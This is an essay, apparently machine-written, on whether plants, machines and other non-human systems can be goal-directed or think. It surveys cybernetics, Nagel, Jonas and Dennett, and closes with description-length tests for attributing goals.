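# Purposeful and Thought-like Action Beyond Humans and Human-like Beings

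## The claim, and the human standard it rejects

Philosophers, biologists and psychologists disagree about which things can act on purpose and which can think. Nearly everyone agrees that humans can do both. Most people say the same of apes, dogs, and imagined aliens who talk and plan much as humans do. People also speak of a vine looking for support or a market deciding on a price, but when pressed they usually explain that they did not mean it literally.

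The *narrow view* is that only humans and beings with similar minds can have purposes or think. The *wide view* is that things quite unlike humans can also act on purpose, solve problems intelligently or think. Suppose a cook crosses her kitchen to get salt, while a potted plant on the windowsill leans towards the light. On the narrow view, the cook acts on purpose because she wants salt and believes the cupboard holds some, while the plant merely grows. If someone turns the pot so that the shoots lean away from the window, they bend back over the following days. The plant ends up facing the light whichever way it starts out, and on the wide view that is a reason to say that the bending has a goal, in a modest but literal sense.

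The two sides can agree on every fact about the plant and still disagree about whether likeness to a human being is part of what "purpose" and "thought" mean, or only how people first learned to use the words. *The brain is not mental!* describes the same split among researchers on cognition (processes such as perceiving, learning and remembering). An "anthropogenic" approach takes human cognition as the model and works down from it, while a "biogenic" approach starts from the facts of biology and works up to the human case.

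### Three claims of different strength

The wide view bundles together three claims, and evidence for a weak one often gets passed off as evidence for a strong one.

The weakest claim is that things unlike humans can be *goal-directed*, meaning they tend to reach a certain outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. This definition doesn't require a belief, a desire or a brain, and the plant seems to meet it.

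A stronger claim is that such things can solve problems intelligently. *Intelligence* here means the ability to reach goals efficiently across varied problems, so a plant that could only bend towards light would not qualify. Other writers define the terms differently. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a 2026 review, reserves "intelligence" for flexible problem solving where more than one response is possible, and uses "cognition" more broadly for integrating information and adjusting later responses to it. An organism could then have cognition without intelligence. *Decision Making in Plants* makes a more limited claim, arguing by analogy with bacteria that plants make decisions. It defines a decision as a choice between courses of action, made by evaluating them in light of collected information, and takes no position on whether plants are intelligent.

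The strongest claim is that things quite unlike humans can think. *Thought* is a process that works with representations or reasons, and a *representation* is an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it. A map, for example, can show a bridge in the wrong place. A puddle doesn't represent the hollow it fits exactly, because it can't be right or wrong about the hollow's shape. Researchers dispute what else thought requires and what role representations play in cognition, which is a broader category. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* lists representational states as one of several rival "marks of the cognitive", the features that would separate cognition from processes such as metabolism. If representational states are the right mark, a plant might steer reliably towards the light without cognition.

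None of these claims settles whether the thing in question is conscious. *Consciousness* means that there is something it is like to be that thing. The philosopher Michael Tye, as Noeth (2019) reports, counts a being as conscious just in case it undergoes experience. The three claims concern what a process does, such as which outcomes it reaches or what its inner states stand for, and this leaves open whether any experience accompanies it. Even in humans, the body holds its temperature steady without the person feeling most of the adjustments, and a forgotten name can come back while the person is busy with something else. Conversely, a creature might feel pain and be hopeless at solving problems. Some philosophers hold that the right kind of processing is enough for experience, but that is a further thesis that needs its own defence.

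### The argument for the wide view

The case for the wide view rests on four premises.

1. What makes an act purposeful is how behaviour relates to outcomes, and not resemblance to us.
2. One can specify that relation, and sometimes measure it, without drawing on human psychology.
3. Some things quite unlike humans meet the specification.
4. Our failure to imagine a process from the inside is no evidence that the process is not thought-like.

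The argument depends mostly on premise 1. A defender of the narrow view can accept that the plant's bending relates to the light as described, but reply that this relation is only a symptom of purpose. A high temperature is a symptom of infection, but running can also raise a person's temperature without any infection. On this view, the cook's steady progress towards the salt is a sign that she has a purpose, but the purpose itself consists in what she wants and believes.

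Premise 2 keeps the argument from being circular. If an observer could find out what a thing aims at only by asking what a person would want in its place, humans would still be the implicit standard. The observer therefore needs another test, such as varying the starting point to see whether the end stays the same, or asking how small a share of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good as the one the process reached.

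Premise 3 is an empirical claim, so it could be false even if the definitions are sound. Premise 4 only removes an objection. Together, the first three premises would show that some things unlike humans act on purpose, but even with the fourth they would not show that any of those things thinks. A reader could accept all four and still believe that only some mammals think. To support its claim about thought, the wide view also needs an account of what a process must do to count as thinking, and evidence that something unlike us does it.

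### Hume and Peirce

Suspicion of the human standard is old. Quartz's *What the study of animal emotions shows us about being human* traces the word "anthropomorphism" to the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who in the fifth century BC mocked Homer's human-shaped gods and joked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses.

The best-known modern statement comes from Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). One speaker, Cleanthes, argues that nature resembles a machine and must therefore have a maker whose mind resembles a human one. The sceptic Philo asks what privilege "this little agitation of the brain which we call thought" has, that people should make it the model of the whole universe. He says thought is one of the principles in nature, along with heat and cold, attraction and repulsion and a hundred others, and people turn to it first out of partiality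 to themselves. Later Philo asks Cleanthes whether he means a mind like the human one, and Cleanthes expresses the narrow view in his answer, "I know of no other."

Philo does not hold the wide view. Right after his question, he supposes that thought may exist only in this narrow corner of the universe, and he sees no reasonable ground to think that the inhabitants of other planets have anything like it. He attacks the use of the human mind as a template and leaves open whether other kinds of minds exist.

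In the last part of the *Dialogues*, Hume has Philo come closer by arguing that human thought probably has some distant likeness to every other operation of nature, even to the way a turnip rots or an animal comes into being. Philo adds that the quarrel over whether to call the source of nature's order a "mind" is largely verbal, because it concerns degrees of likeness, and people can argue forever about whether Hannibal was a great man or a very great one. This should worry anyone attracted to the wide view, because if everything is remotely analogous to thought, we learn very little by calling a plant thought-like. Philo blames the trouble on the lack of any exact measure for such qualities, which suggests that finding one would be the remedy. Premise 2 relies on the possibility of such a measure, at least for purpose.

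The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went much further. "Thought is not necessarily connected with a brain," he wrote in 1906. He found it in the work of bees and crystals and throughout the physical world, and he held that its presence there was as undeniable as the colours and shapes of objects. This view was part of a large system that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* (2001), included a theory of signs and an evolutionary metaphysics that treats mind and matter as one. Peirce held that thought works through signs, and that a sign needs only one "quasi-mind" to utter it and another to interpret it. He was willing to count the sheet on which a logician draws diagrams as a quasi-mind.

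Peirce's remark alone offers little to a reader who does not share his metaphysics. If "thought" is broad enough to include crystals, the word also no longer distinguishes things that think from things that do not. Biologists who favour the wide view today usually make a more modest claim. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on a brainless slime mould, argues that all organisms face similar challenges and would gain from detecting, storing and learning from information about their surroundings, so it is strange that people have reserved the word "cognition" for the minority with nervous systems. This argument shows only that brainless organisms would benefit from cognition, and experiments are needed to determine whether they have it.

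### Motives for the narrow view

Holders of the narrow view have better reasons than the partiality Philo accused them of. One is that everyone's first example of a mind is their own. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan built a method on this in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), where he imagines a chronometer that can reason and studies other timepieces without opening them. Because it has to explain their moving hands in terms of its own works, it will credit every clock with a mainspring and a balance-wheel, including those that run on weights and a pendulum. Morgan then lets the chronometer open the other cases. It infers a similar but simpler psychology when it finds works like its own but less finished, and it declines to give a definite opinion on the kitchen clock, which has weights and a pendulum.

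In Morgan's analogy, the kitchen clocks stand for insects, molluscs and the amoeba. He thought their mental states might be similar to human ones or markedly different, and he confined his book to the higher vertebrates. The analogy therefore supports withholding judgement about such creatures, whereas the narrow view requires a denial. Premise 4 is a warning against the chronometer's mistake about the mainspring, which is to assume that the only mechanism it knows from the inside is the only one possible.

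Morgan is now best known for *Morgan's canon*, the rule that one should never interpret an action as the work of a higher mental faculty if one can interpret it as the work of a lower one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how his dog lifted a gate latch with its head by accident and then learned the trick. A visitor who saw only the learned trick might have thought the dog understood latches. Another standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse famous because it seemed to solve mathematical problems. *Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?* explains that the horse was reacting to the emotions and facial expressions of the people around it.

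Morgan's canon favours explanations that invoke "lower" faculties, though many scientists take it as advice to prefer simpler explanations. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". Crediting a dog with reason is often the simplest explanation, which is why people mistakenly accept it. His grounds for the canon were evolutionary, and Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace them to two assumptions: that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

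Critics of the simplicity reading ask what is supposed to be simple. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explaining chimpanzees' behaviour by association alone assumes fewer mental processes, but granting them human-like causal learning may assume fewer evolutionary changes, because they are so closely related to humans. Still, in the survey reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of the researchers sampled agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments, though many of those who commented warned against applying it blindly.

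Morgan's canon is less of an obstacle to the wide view than it looks. It concerns higher faculties, so it applies to claims about thought but hardly to claims about goal-directedness. It also places the burden of proof on those who attribute a higher faculty to an animal, and failing to meet that burden does not show that the faculty is absent. Morgan himself added that the canon allows behavior to be explained by a higher process when independent evidence shows that the animal has that process.

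One reason for caution is that people see purpose so readily. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 women students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical version, a man is waiting for a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

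The experimenters showed the film to two further groups but told them to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers are weak evidence of what viewers see unprompted. They do show how much the details of the movement matter. Of the 36 students who saw the film run forwards, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it. Another 44 watched it backwards, and all but two still described human actions, but their stories varied widely. In one the triangle was a prisoner, in another a father quarrelling over a child.

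Movement alone, then, is enough to make people see motives in cardboard shapes. This is a strong reason not to rely on impressions, including the feeling that a plant or a cell is trying to do something. It is a weaker objection to the four premises, which call for a test instead of an impression. The triangle fails the test for goal-directedness because it would follow the same path in the film whatever anyone put in its way. The purpose behind the movements belonged to the experimenters who arranged them.

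### The opposite error

*Anthropomorphism* is the ascription of human mental traits to something without sufficient evidence. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that the reverse mistake is just as real, and in 1997 he named it "anthropodenial". A Way with Words' *anthropodenial* quotes his definition: "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals", or to the animal-like characteristics of ourselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*, de Waal traced scientists' resistance to anthropomorphism to a belief that humans are exceptional. He also complained that scientists and philosophers raise the standard whenever an animal turns out to have a supposedly human ability. Smits objected in *Assessing Frans de Waal's Assessment of Animal Intelligence* that de Waal was replacing one dogma with another.

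The objection has some merit if people use "anthropodenial" to label anyone who asks for more evidence. Used carefully, though, the word describes a real risk. An observer who follows Morgan's canon strictly will seldom credit an animal with a faculty it lacks, but will sometimes miss one it has. How to balance these two mistakes depends on the consequences of each, which the canon doesn't take into account.

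De Waal's term, anthropodenial, still uses humans as the standard, because it refers to overlooking a *humanlike* characteristic. That suits chimpanzees, which are our close relatives, much better than it suits a cell or an ant colony, because whatever purpose or intelligence these have may not be humanlike at all. Overlooking purpose or intelligence of that kind would be neither anthropomorphism nor anthropodenial, and the mistake has no established name.

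## Goal-directed behaviour without a human-like mind

A test for purpose that does not rely on human psychology has to specify what pattern of behaviour to look for. The best-known attempt is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The essay considers only how an object's output relates to its input and ignores its internal structure. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's work during the Second World War on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, which Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

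### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, so their account relies mostly on a second idea, *negative feedback*. In negative feedback, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next, in a way that tends to close the gap.

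Thermostats later became the standard example, though the essay does not mention them. A thermostat controls the heating according to the room's temperature, which the heating in turn changes. Suppose someone sets the dial to 20 degrees when the room is at 17. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends with temperature, and at 17 degrees it closes a circuit that turns on the heating. As the room warms, the strip bends the other way, until at about 20 degrees it opens the circuit and the heating stops. If someone then opens a window, the room cools and the strip closes the circuit again.

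The essay's example was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, and a guided missile works the same way. A sensor detects heat or sound from the target and measures how far the target lies to one side of the missile's heading. The fins turn the missile to reduce this error and straighten as the error shrinks. If the target swerves, the error grows and the missile turns again, whereas an unguided shell would carry on towards where the target used to be.

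Feedback can also make errors worse. If the missile turns too far before the correction takes effect, the next correction is larger and in the opposite direction, and the swings can grow until the missile misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Based on this similarity, the researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

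"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random, though a clock fits neither category well. Its movement is orderly, but it is not purposeful because its hands move towards no particular final condition. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. A snake's strike at a frog does not, because it is too fast for signals from the frog to correct it. Behaviour that uses feedback may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. The paper suggests that humans may differ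 from other mammals partly in reaching higher orders of prediction.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" puts people on the same scale as amoebas and torpedoes, but its argument for taking purpose seriously starts from the human case. It says that a person lifting a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions. A defender of the narrow view can accept this and argue that a torpedo never selects a purpose.

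### Too many purposes, and goals that do not exist

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the essay's definitions were far too broad. The essay counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor (1950) pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that a perfectly static object would then show behaviour if the things around it moved. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief that the behaviour will help to satisfy it, though neither has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapsed under him had believed, in this sense, that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

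In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was little in the essay to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They accepted some of the breadth of their definition of purpose. As Tugby notes in *Teleology*, they counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed and argued that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. A weapon, for example, might reliably hunt down targets that nobody intended it to hit. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another example, a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked how the analysis of the car's behaviour would differ if sensors and controls were steering instead of a human being. The difference matters very little for predicting where the car will go, but Taylor asked whether predicting the movement is enough to establish a purpose.

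A different problem arises when the goal does not exist. When a cat waits at an empty mousehole, it seems obvious that the cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach and none to send the signals that feedback requires. Taylor raised this difficulty in 1950, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it over the following years. In Scheffler's example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, which never opens. If behaviour has a goal only because it succeeds in reaching one, the dog's pawing has no goal.

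When goal-directed behaviour fails, it is also unclear what the goal was. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. There ought to be an answer as to whether he was crying for milk, for play or for a cuddle, but the crying and its results do not settle which.

### Persistence and plasticity

From the 1950s onward, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to repair the theory by describing the pattern of behaviour more exactly. The pattern has two parts. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it adjusts when something threatens to divert it from that end. An observer can test for both by moving or disturbing the system, as when someone turns the potted plant away from the window.

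Nagel's version starts with a system S in a goal state G, and with parts A, B and C whose states affect whether S stays in G. Suppose A changes in a way that would by itself take S out of G. S is directed towards G if B and C then change to keep S in G or bring it back. This must hold for a range of changes in A, and the wider the range, the more strongly directed the system is. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If a person drinks a lot of water, the kidneys remove more water from the blood and the muscles release less into it.

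None of this refers to beliefs or desires, but it does not yet account for the cat's behaviour, since the cat catches nothing by any route. The natural fix is to ask what the cat *would* do. If a mouse came out, the cat would pounce, and if the mouse ran left, the cat would turn left. Similarly, Scheffler's dog would leave if someone opened the door.

A dog that wants to get out might still not leave. If it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay, even though it wanted to get out a moment earlier. One could say that the dog would leave *provided its goal did not change*, but this uses the word "goal" to define a goal. Saying that the dog would leave under ideal conditions has the same problem, because one has to know the goal to know which conditions are ideal. Tugby adds that something must make these statements about the dog true, and the obvious candidate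 is its goal. He concludes that such patterns of behaviour are evidence of goal-directedness but do not constitute it.

Another repair puts a representation of the goal inside the system. Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, so the thermostat has a goal even if the room never reaches it. Critics reply that the dial represents a temperature only to the people who read it. *Mistakes in action* suggests, more modestly, that in living things markers for a goal, rather than the goal itself, start and stop an action. The smell of mouse could then keep the cat waiting at the hole after the mouse has gone. This leaves open why the smell is a marker for a mouse rather than the cat's goal. The paper's answer relies on what an animal needs to survive, and not only on patterns in its movements.

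### The ball in the bowl

A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when pushed in any direction, so it reaches the same place from many starting points and despite many disturbances. Similarly, a pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind gradually returns to rest. Few people would say that either has a goal. Nagel agreed, and worried that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless.

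He therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another except where the system itself links them. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates a steam engine by letting in less steam as the engine speeds up. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the machine's construction links the two. When someone moves the ball, by contrast, the laws of motion immediately fix the restoring force.

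Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tested several versions of this condition by devising stranger pendulums. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets the requirement for two independent variables. One with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets the requirement for two independent restoring forces. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood. Nagel's final version does no better, because the bowl has a structure too. If the bowl shatters, nothing balances a push on the ball, just as nothing controls the engine's speed after the governor comes off.

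Bedau's examples count against Nagel only if we are sure that a magnet cannot give a pendulum a goal. One could say that the ball is goal-directed, but only slightly. It returns to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl but not from the table, whereas a guided missile can correct for a much wider range of disturbances. Tugby treats this as a serious option, and it answers Nagel's worry about uselessness. A concept that applies to almost everything can still be useful if things differ in degree, as they do in temperature.

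Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree does not solve the problem of malfunction. Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C jams and holds the room at 30°C, whatever the dial shows. Its behaviour is now persistent and plastic with respect to 30°C, so by the behavioural test 30°C is its goal. Yet most people would say that it is failing to keep the room at 20°C.

On the biologist Daniel McShea's account, a goal-directed thing is a smaller entity guided by a larger field in which it moves. A bacterium swimming towards food is guided by a chemical gradient, in which the concentration of food rises in one direction. Natural selection may explain why bacteria can find food, but it does not steer a bacterium while it swims. Because the gradient extends well beyond the bacterium, it can guide the bacterium back after a collision or a wrong turn, which accounts for persistence, and it can guide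 bacteria from many starting points, which accounts for plasticity. The bacterium must also have some freedom to move independently of the field, or it could never stray and return.

The account explains missing goals fairly well, since a smell can linger after its source has gone. It is less clear whose goal the field explains. A stone in the same sunlight as a plant does not bend, so the plant's internal machinery must matter as well. McShea argues that this machinery cannot determine by itself which way the plant should bend, because the direction of the light is a fact about the plant's surroundings. He extends the idea to people, suggesting that what someone wants probably acts as a field within the brain, and that a smaller mechanism inside this field produces particular actions. This conjecture reverses the usual order of explanation by modelling human wanting on simpler cases.

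### Goals of a system's own

Bedau thought that behaviour has a goal only if it benefits something, and that no extra mechanism could supply this missing element to the pendulums. Nothing benefits when a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. But if an animal had the marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the same movements would help it stay upright and would be part of a goal-directed system. The beneficiary need not have a mind. Water is good for a plant, for example, whereas the vortex in a draining bath needs water to continue but has no interests for the water to serve. Bedau did not explain why a plant has interests and a vortex does not.

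In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas accused cybernetics of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. A torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that fires it, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits. An animal must eat to survive, so its search for food matters to the animal itself. Rosenblueth and Wiener's runaway weapon does not refute this, because it shows only that a machine's behaviour can depart from its designer's plan, not that anything matters to the machine.

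Later writers turned Jonas's idea into an account of how living things are organised. A cell's chemistry makes the membrane and enzymes that keep that chemistry going. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. A thermostat does not make its own parts, and it stays intact even if it fails to keep the room warm. Philosophers in the organisational tradition think a cell's kind of self-maintenance gives a system goals of its own. So do those in the related enactive tradition, which grounds mind in the activity of living bodies. On this view, a process malfunctions when it fails to do what keeps the system going.

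Many goals have little to do with staying alive, though. Some salmon die after spawning, and a hunger striker may knowingly starve. Barandiaran and Rama partly answer this objection in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They describe goals as temporary states towards which an organism's sensing and moving tend to settle, and they link these goals to maintaining its organised ways of acting. A goal might then sustain a way of life and not just a body. But the more ways of life the theory includes, the less the original point about survival helps to explain goals.

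Self-maintenance alone may also be too weak a criterion, since even a candle flame gives off the heat that melts and vaporises the wax it burns. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) compare a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell. All four can show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the paper argues that the standards governing their persistence have different origins. It also separates several conditions that other writers often treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that constrain its own processes while exchanging matter with its surroundings. It is goal-directed if its activity is biased towards keeping itself viable. It is an agent if it also anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its environment accordingly, provided that this anticipation arises from its own organisation.

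The 1943 classification also gave prediction a special place. It would count a missile that extrapolates its target's path as predictive, but López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory would presumably not count the missile as an agent, because its engineers supplied the prediction and nothing in the missile depends on getting the answer right. López-Díaz and Gershenson mean their theory to cover artificial systems as well as cells and larger organisms, and they do not define agency as exclusive to living things. They present the theory as a research programme that experiments could provide evidence against.

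### Which cases qualify, and whether they must be like us

The definitions disagree most about simple machines.

| What a goal requires | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Amoeba following food | Cat at an empty mousehole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback from the goal | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since there is no mouse to send signals |
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, to a small degree | Yes | Yes | Only if what the cat would do counts |
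| Benefit to something | Only as part of a larger system | Yes, to its users | Yes | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Belief and desire | No | No | Probably not | Yes, if cats have them |

Only Taylor's account, in the last row, requires anything like a mind, and that mind need not be human. Jonas thought that people recognise purpose in other organisms because people are living bodies themselves, but this concerns how people find out about purposes and does not limit which things have them.

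A comparison with humans could still be hidden in the examples used to test these definitions. Philosophers rejected or revised the definitions because they felt sure that a woodpecker has a goal and a pendulum does not. Okasha (2022) questions that confidence in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. A tadpole turns into a frog and a salmon finds its home stream through quite different processes, and understanding one teaches us nothing about the other. Perhaps people group them together only because both *look* like something a conscious agent would aim at. In that case, people would be projecting goal-directedness onto nature, much as Heider and Simmel's students saw a fight between cardboard triangles. Okasha thinks the best candidate for a real common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about.

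His argument gives good reason to doubt that everything on the usual list belongs to a single natural kind. It counts less against the wide view's weakest claim, that things unlike humans can be goal-directed. Whether a plant is goal-directed in that modest sense is a matter for experiment, regardless of what the plant reminds people of. But this sense is so broad that it also includes the ball in the bowl.

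Okasha also observes that people are not especially persistent. They change their minds, get distracted and give up. A cook who looks for salt in one cupboard, finds none and serves the soup without it is less persistent than a thermostat, but her search was certainly goal-directed.

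## Attributing goals because they predict behaviour

Anyone who knows that the cook wants salt can predict which cupboard she will open, even if she soon gives up. In *Intentional Systems*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) based an account of purpose on such predictions. Roughly, a thing has a goal if treating it as though it had one is a good way to predict what it will do. It does not matter what the thing is made of or whether it resembles a person, which suits the wide view. Critics object that nearly anything can have a goal by this standard.

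### Three stances on one chess computer

Dennett's example is a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would apply the laws of physics to the exact state of the machine's parts to work out its reply. That would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will work as its designers intended. Someone who knew the program could work out the move by following its instructions step by step.

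Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict in this way, so a player has to use the *intentional stance* instead. The player assumes that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win, works out the most rational move given that knowledge and that goal, and expects the computer to make it. The prediction fails if the program has a weakness or the player isn't good enough to find the best move, but it often works when no other method is practical. Dennett wrote that anyone who dislikes talk of a computer's wants can refuse to use it, but must then accept losing to the computer.

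Dennett also imagined explorers on a distant planet whose inhabitants move, reproduce and react to events, but may be unlike humans in every other way. If natural selection shaped the inhabitants, the explorers could work out what endangers and sustains them, and from that what the inhabitants ought to want and notice. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because the explorers bring only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. If their predictions keep coming true, they also have evidence for the desires and perceptions they ascribe, and "anthropomorphizing" is hardly the right word.

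Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, holding that there is nothing more to having beliefs and desires than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. He noted that the stance works a little even on clams, thermostats and apple trees. An electrician had once explained to him how to protect a water pump from lightning, saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett admitted that the list was motley, and it clearly needs some sorting.

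### Real patterns and the length of a description

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. Suppose someone sends a friend a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, a bit being one yes-or-no answer. If each row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, the sender can state that rule in far fewer bits. If a few dots break the rule, the sender can list the exceptions and still save space, but with enough exceptions the saving disappears.

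Goals and beliefs, he argued, are real patterns in behaviour. His best illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it is on at the next step; otherwise it is off. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a working computer out of shapes that move across this grid, and such a computer could play chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the game by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the shapes were playing chess could make much the same prediction by working out white's best move. The second observer has found a much shorter description of what the machine does, but not an extra ingredient inside it, since nothing in this world is hidden.

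This suggests a test. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an observer should attribute a goal to something only if stating the goal, and how good the thing is at reaching it, shortens the total message needed to describe its behaviour.

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver every turn a mouse made in 100 mazes, with ten turns in each. At every junction, one turn led towards a piece of cheese and the other led away, and both sender and receiver have maps showing where the cheese was. Listing every turn takes 1,000 bits. If the mouse always turned the right way, the sender could write "it heads for the cheese", which might take 60 bits, and the receiver could work out all the turns from the maps. If the mouse went wrong 5% of the time, the sender would also need about 286 bits to identify the wrong turns, making the message roughly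 350 bits long, which is still much shorter than the full list. But if the mouse went wrong half the time, identifying the wrong turns would take the full 1,000 bits, and mentioning the cheese would only make the message longer.

If a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, the rule "always heads" might describe the tosses in 20 bits. "The coin wants to land heads and always gets what it wants" predicts the same tosses but is longer, so mentioning a want adds nothing useful. No rule like "always turn left" covers the mouse, because its turns change whenever the cheese moves. Yudkowsky argues more generally that goals are worth mentioning when an observer who disturbs a thing can no longer predict its steps but can still predict where it will end up. This is close to the persistence and plasticity that Nagel and others looked for, but it also takes into account how much longer a goal makes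 the description.

Length matters because a rule such as "turn towards the stronger smell of cheese" may be about as short as a statement of the goal. The test then gives no reason to prefer either, and the observer needs a new experiment, such as putting the cheese behind glass, where the mouse can see it but not smell it.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) starts from the intuition that something is not an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. This seems to conflict with attributing goals because they predict behaviour, but the coin and the mouse show how to reconcile the two ideas. Attributing a goal is justified when it makes an otherwise long description of the behaviour short.

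### The lectern that wants to stay put

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that if we can make something an intentional system by attributing beliefs and goals that predict its behaviour, then anything is one. His example was the lectern in his lecture room. It could be described as a perfectly rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does.

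The problem has a more general version in decision theory, where a *utility function* gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent prefers it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out the AI researcher Rohin Shah's argument that maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function could assign 1 to whatever it does in each situation, and by that standard it never makes a mistake.

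Dennett replied that attributing wants to the lectern gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We already knew it would do nothing, and we made up beliefs and desires to fit. The length test makes this reply more exact, and it also easily handles the twitching creature. A function that rewards each actual twitch has to list the twitches, so stating it takes as long as describing the behaviour directly.

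The lectern is harder to rule out. "It wants to stay where it is" predicts years of behaviour and is much shorter than a minute-by-minute record of the lectern's position, so by the 1991 criterion alone it seems to describe a real pattern. *Measuring Optimization Power* explicitly states a further condition, that there must be no better description that leaves out goals. The lectern fails this condition because "it stays where it is" predicts the same behaviour. The condition probably rules out the lightning too, and it puts the potted plant in doubt, since "the shoots bend towards the light" is about as short as "the plant wants light".

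The extra condition has a drawback, as Yudkowsky concedes in his essay. A sufficiently powerful mind might model human brains as moving parts and not need to mention human goals. The philosopher Robert Nozick had put a similar case to Dennett, in which Martians could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. Would people then have no beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view?

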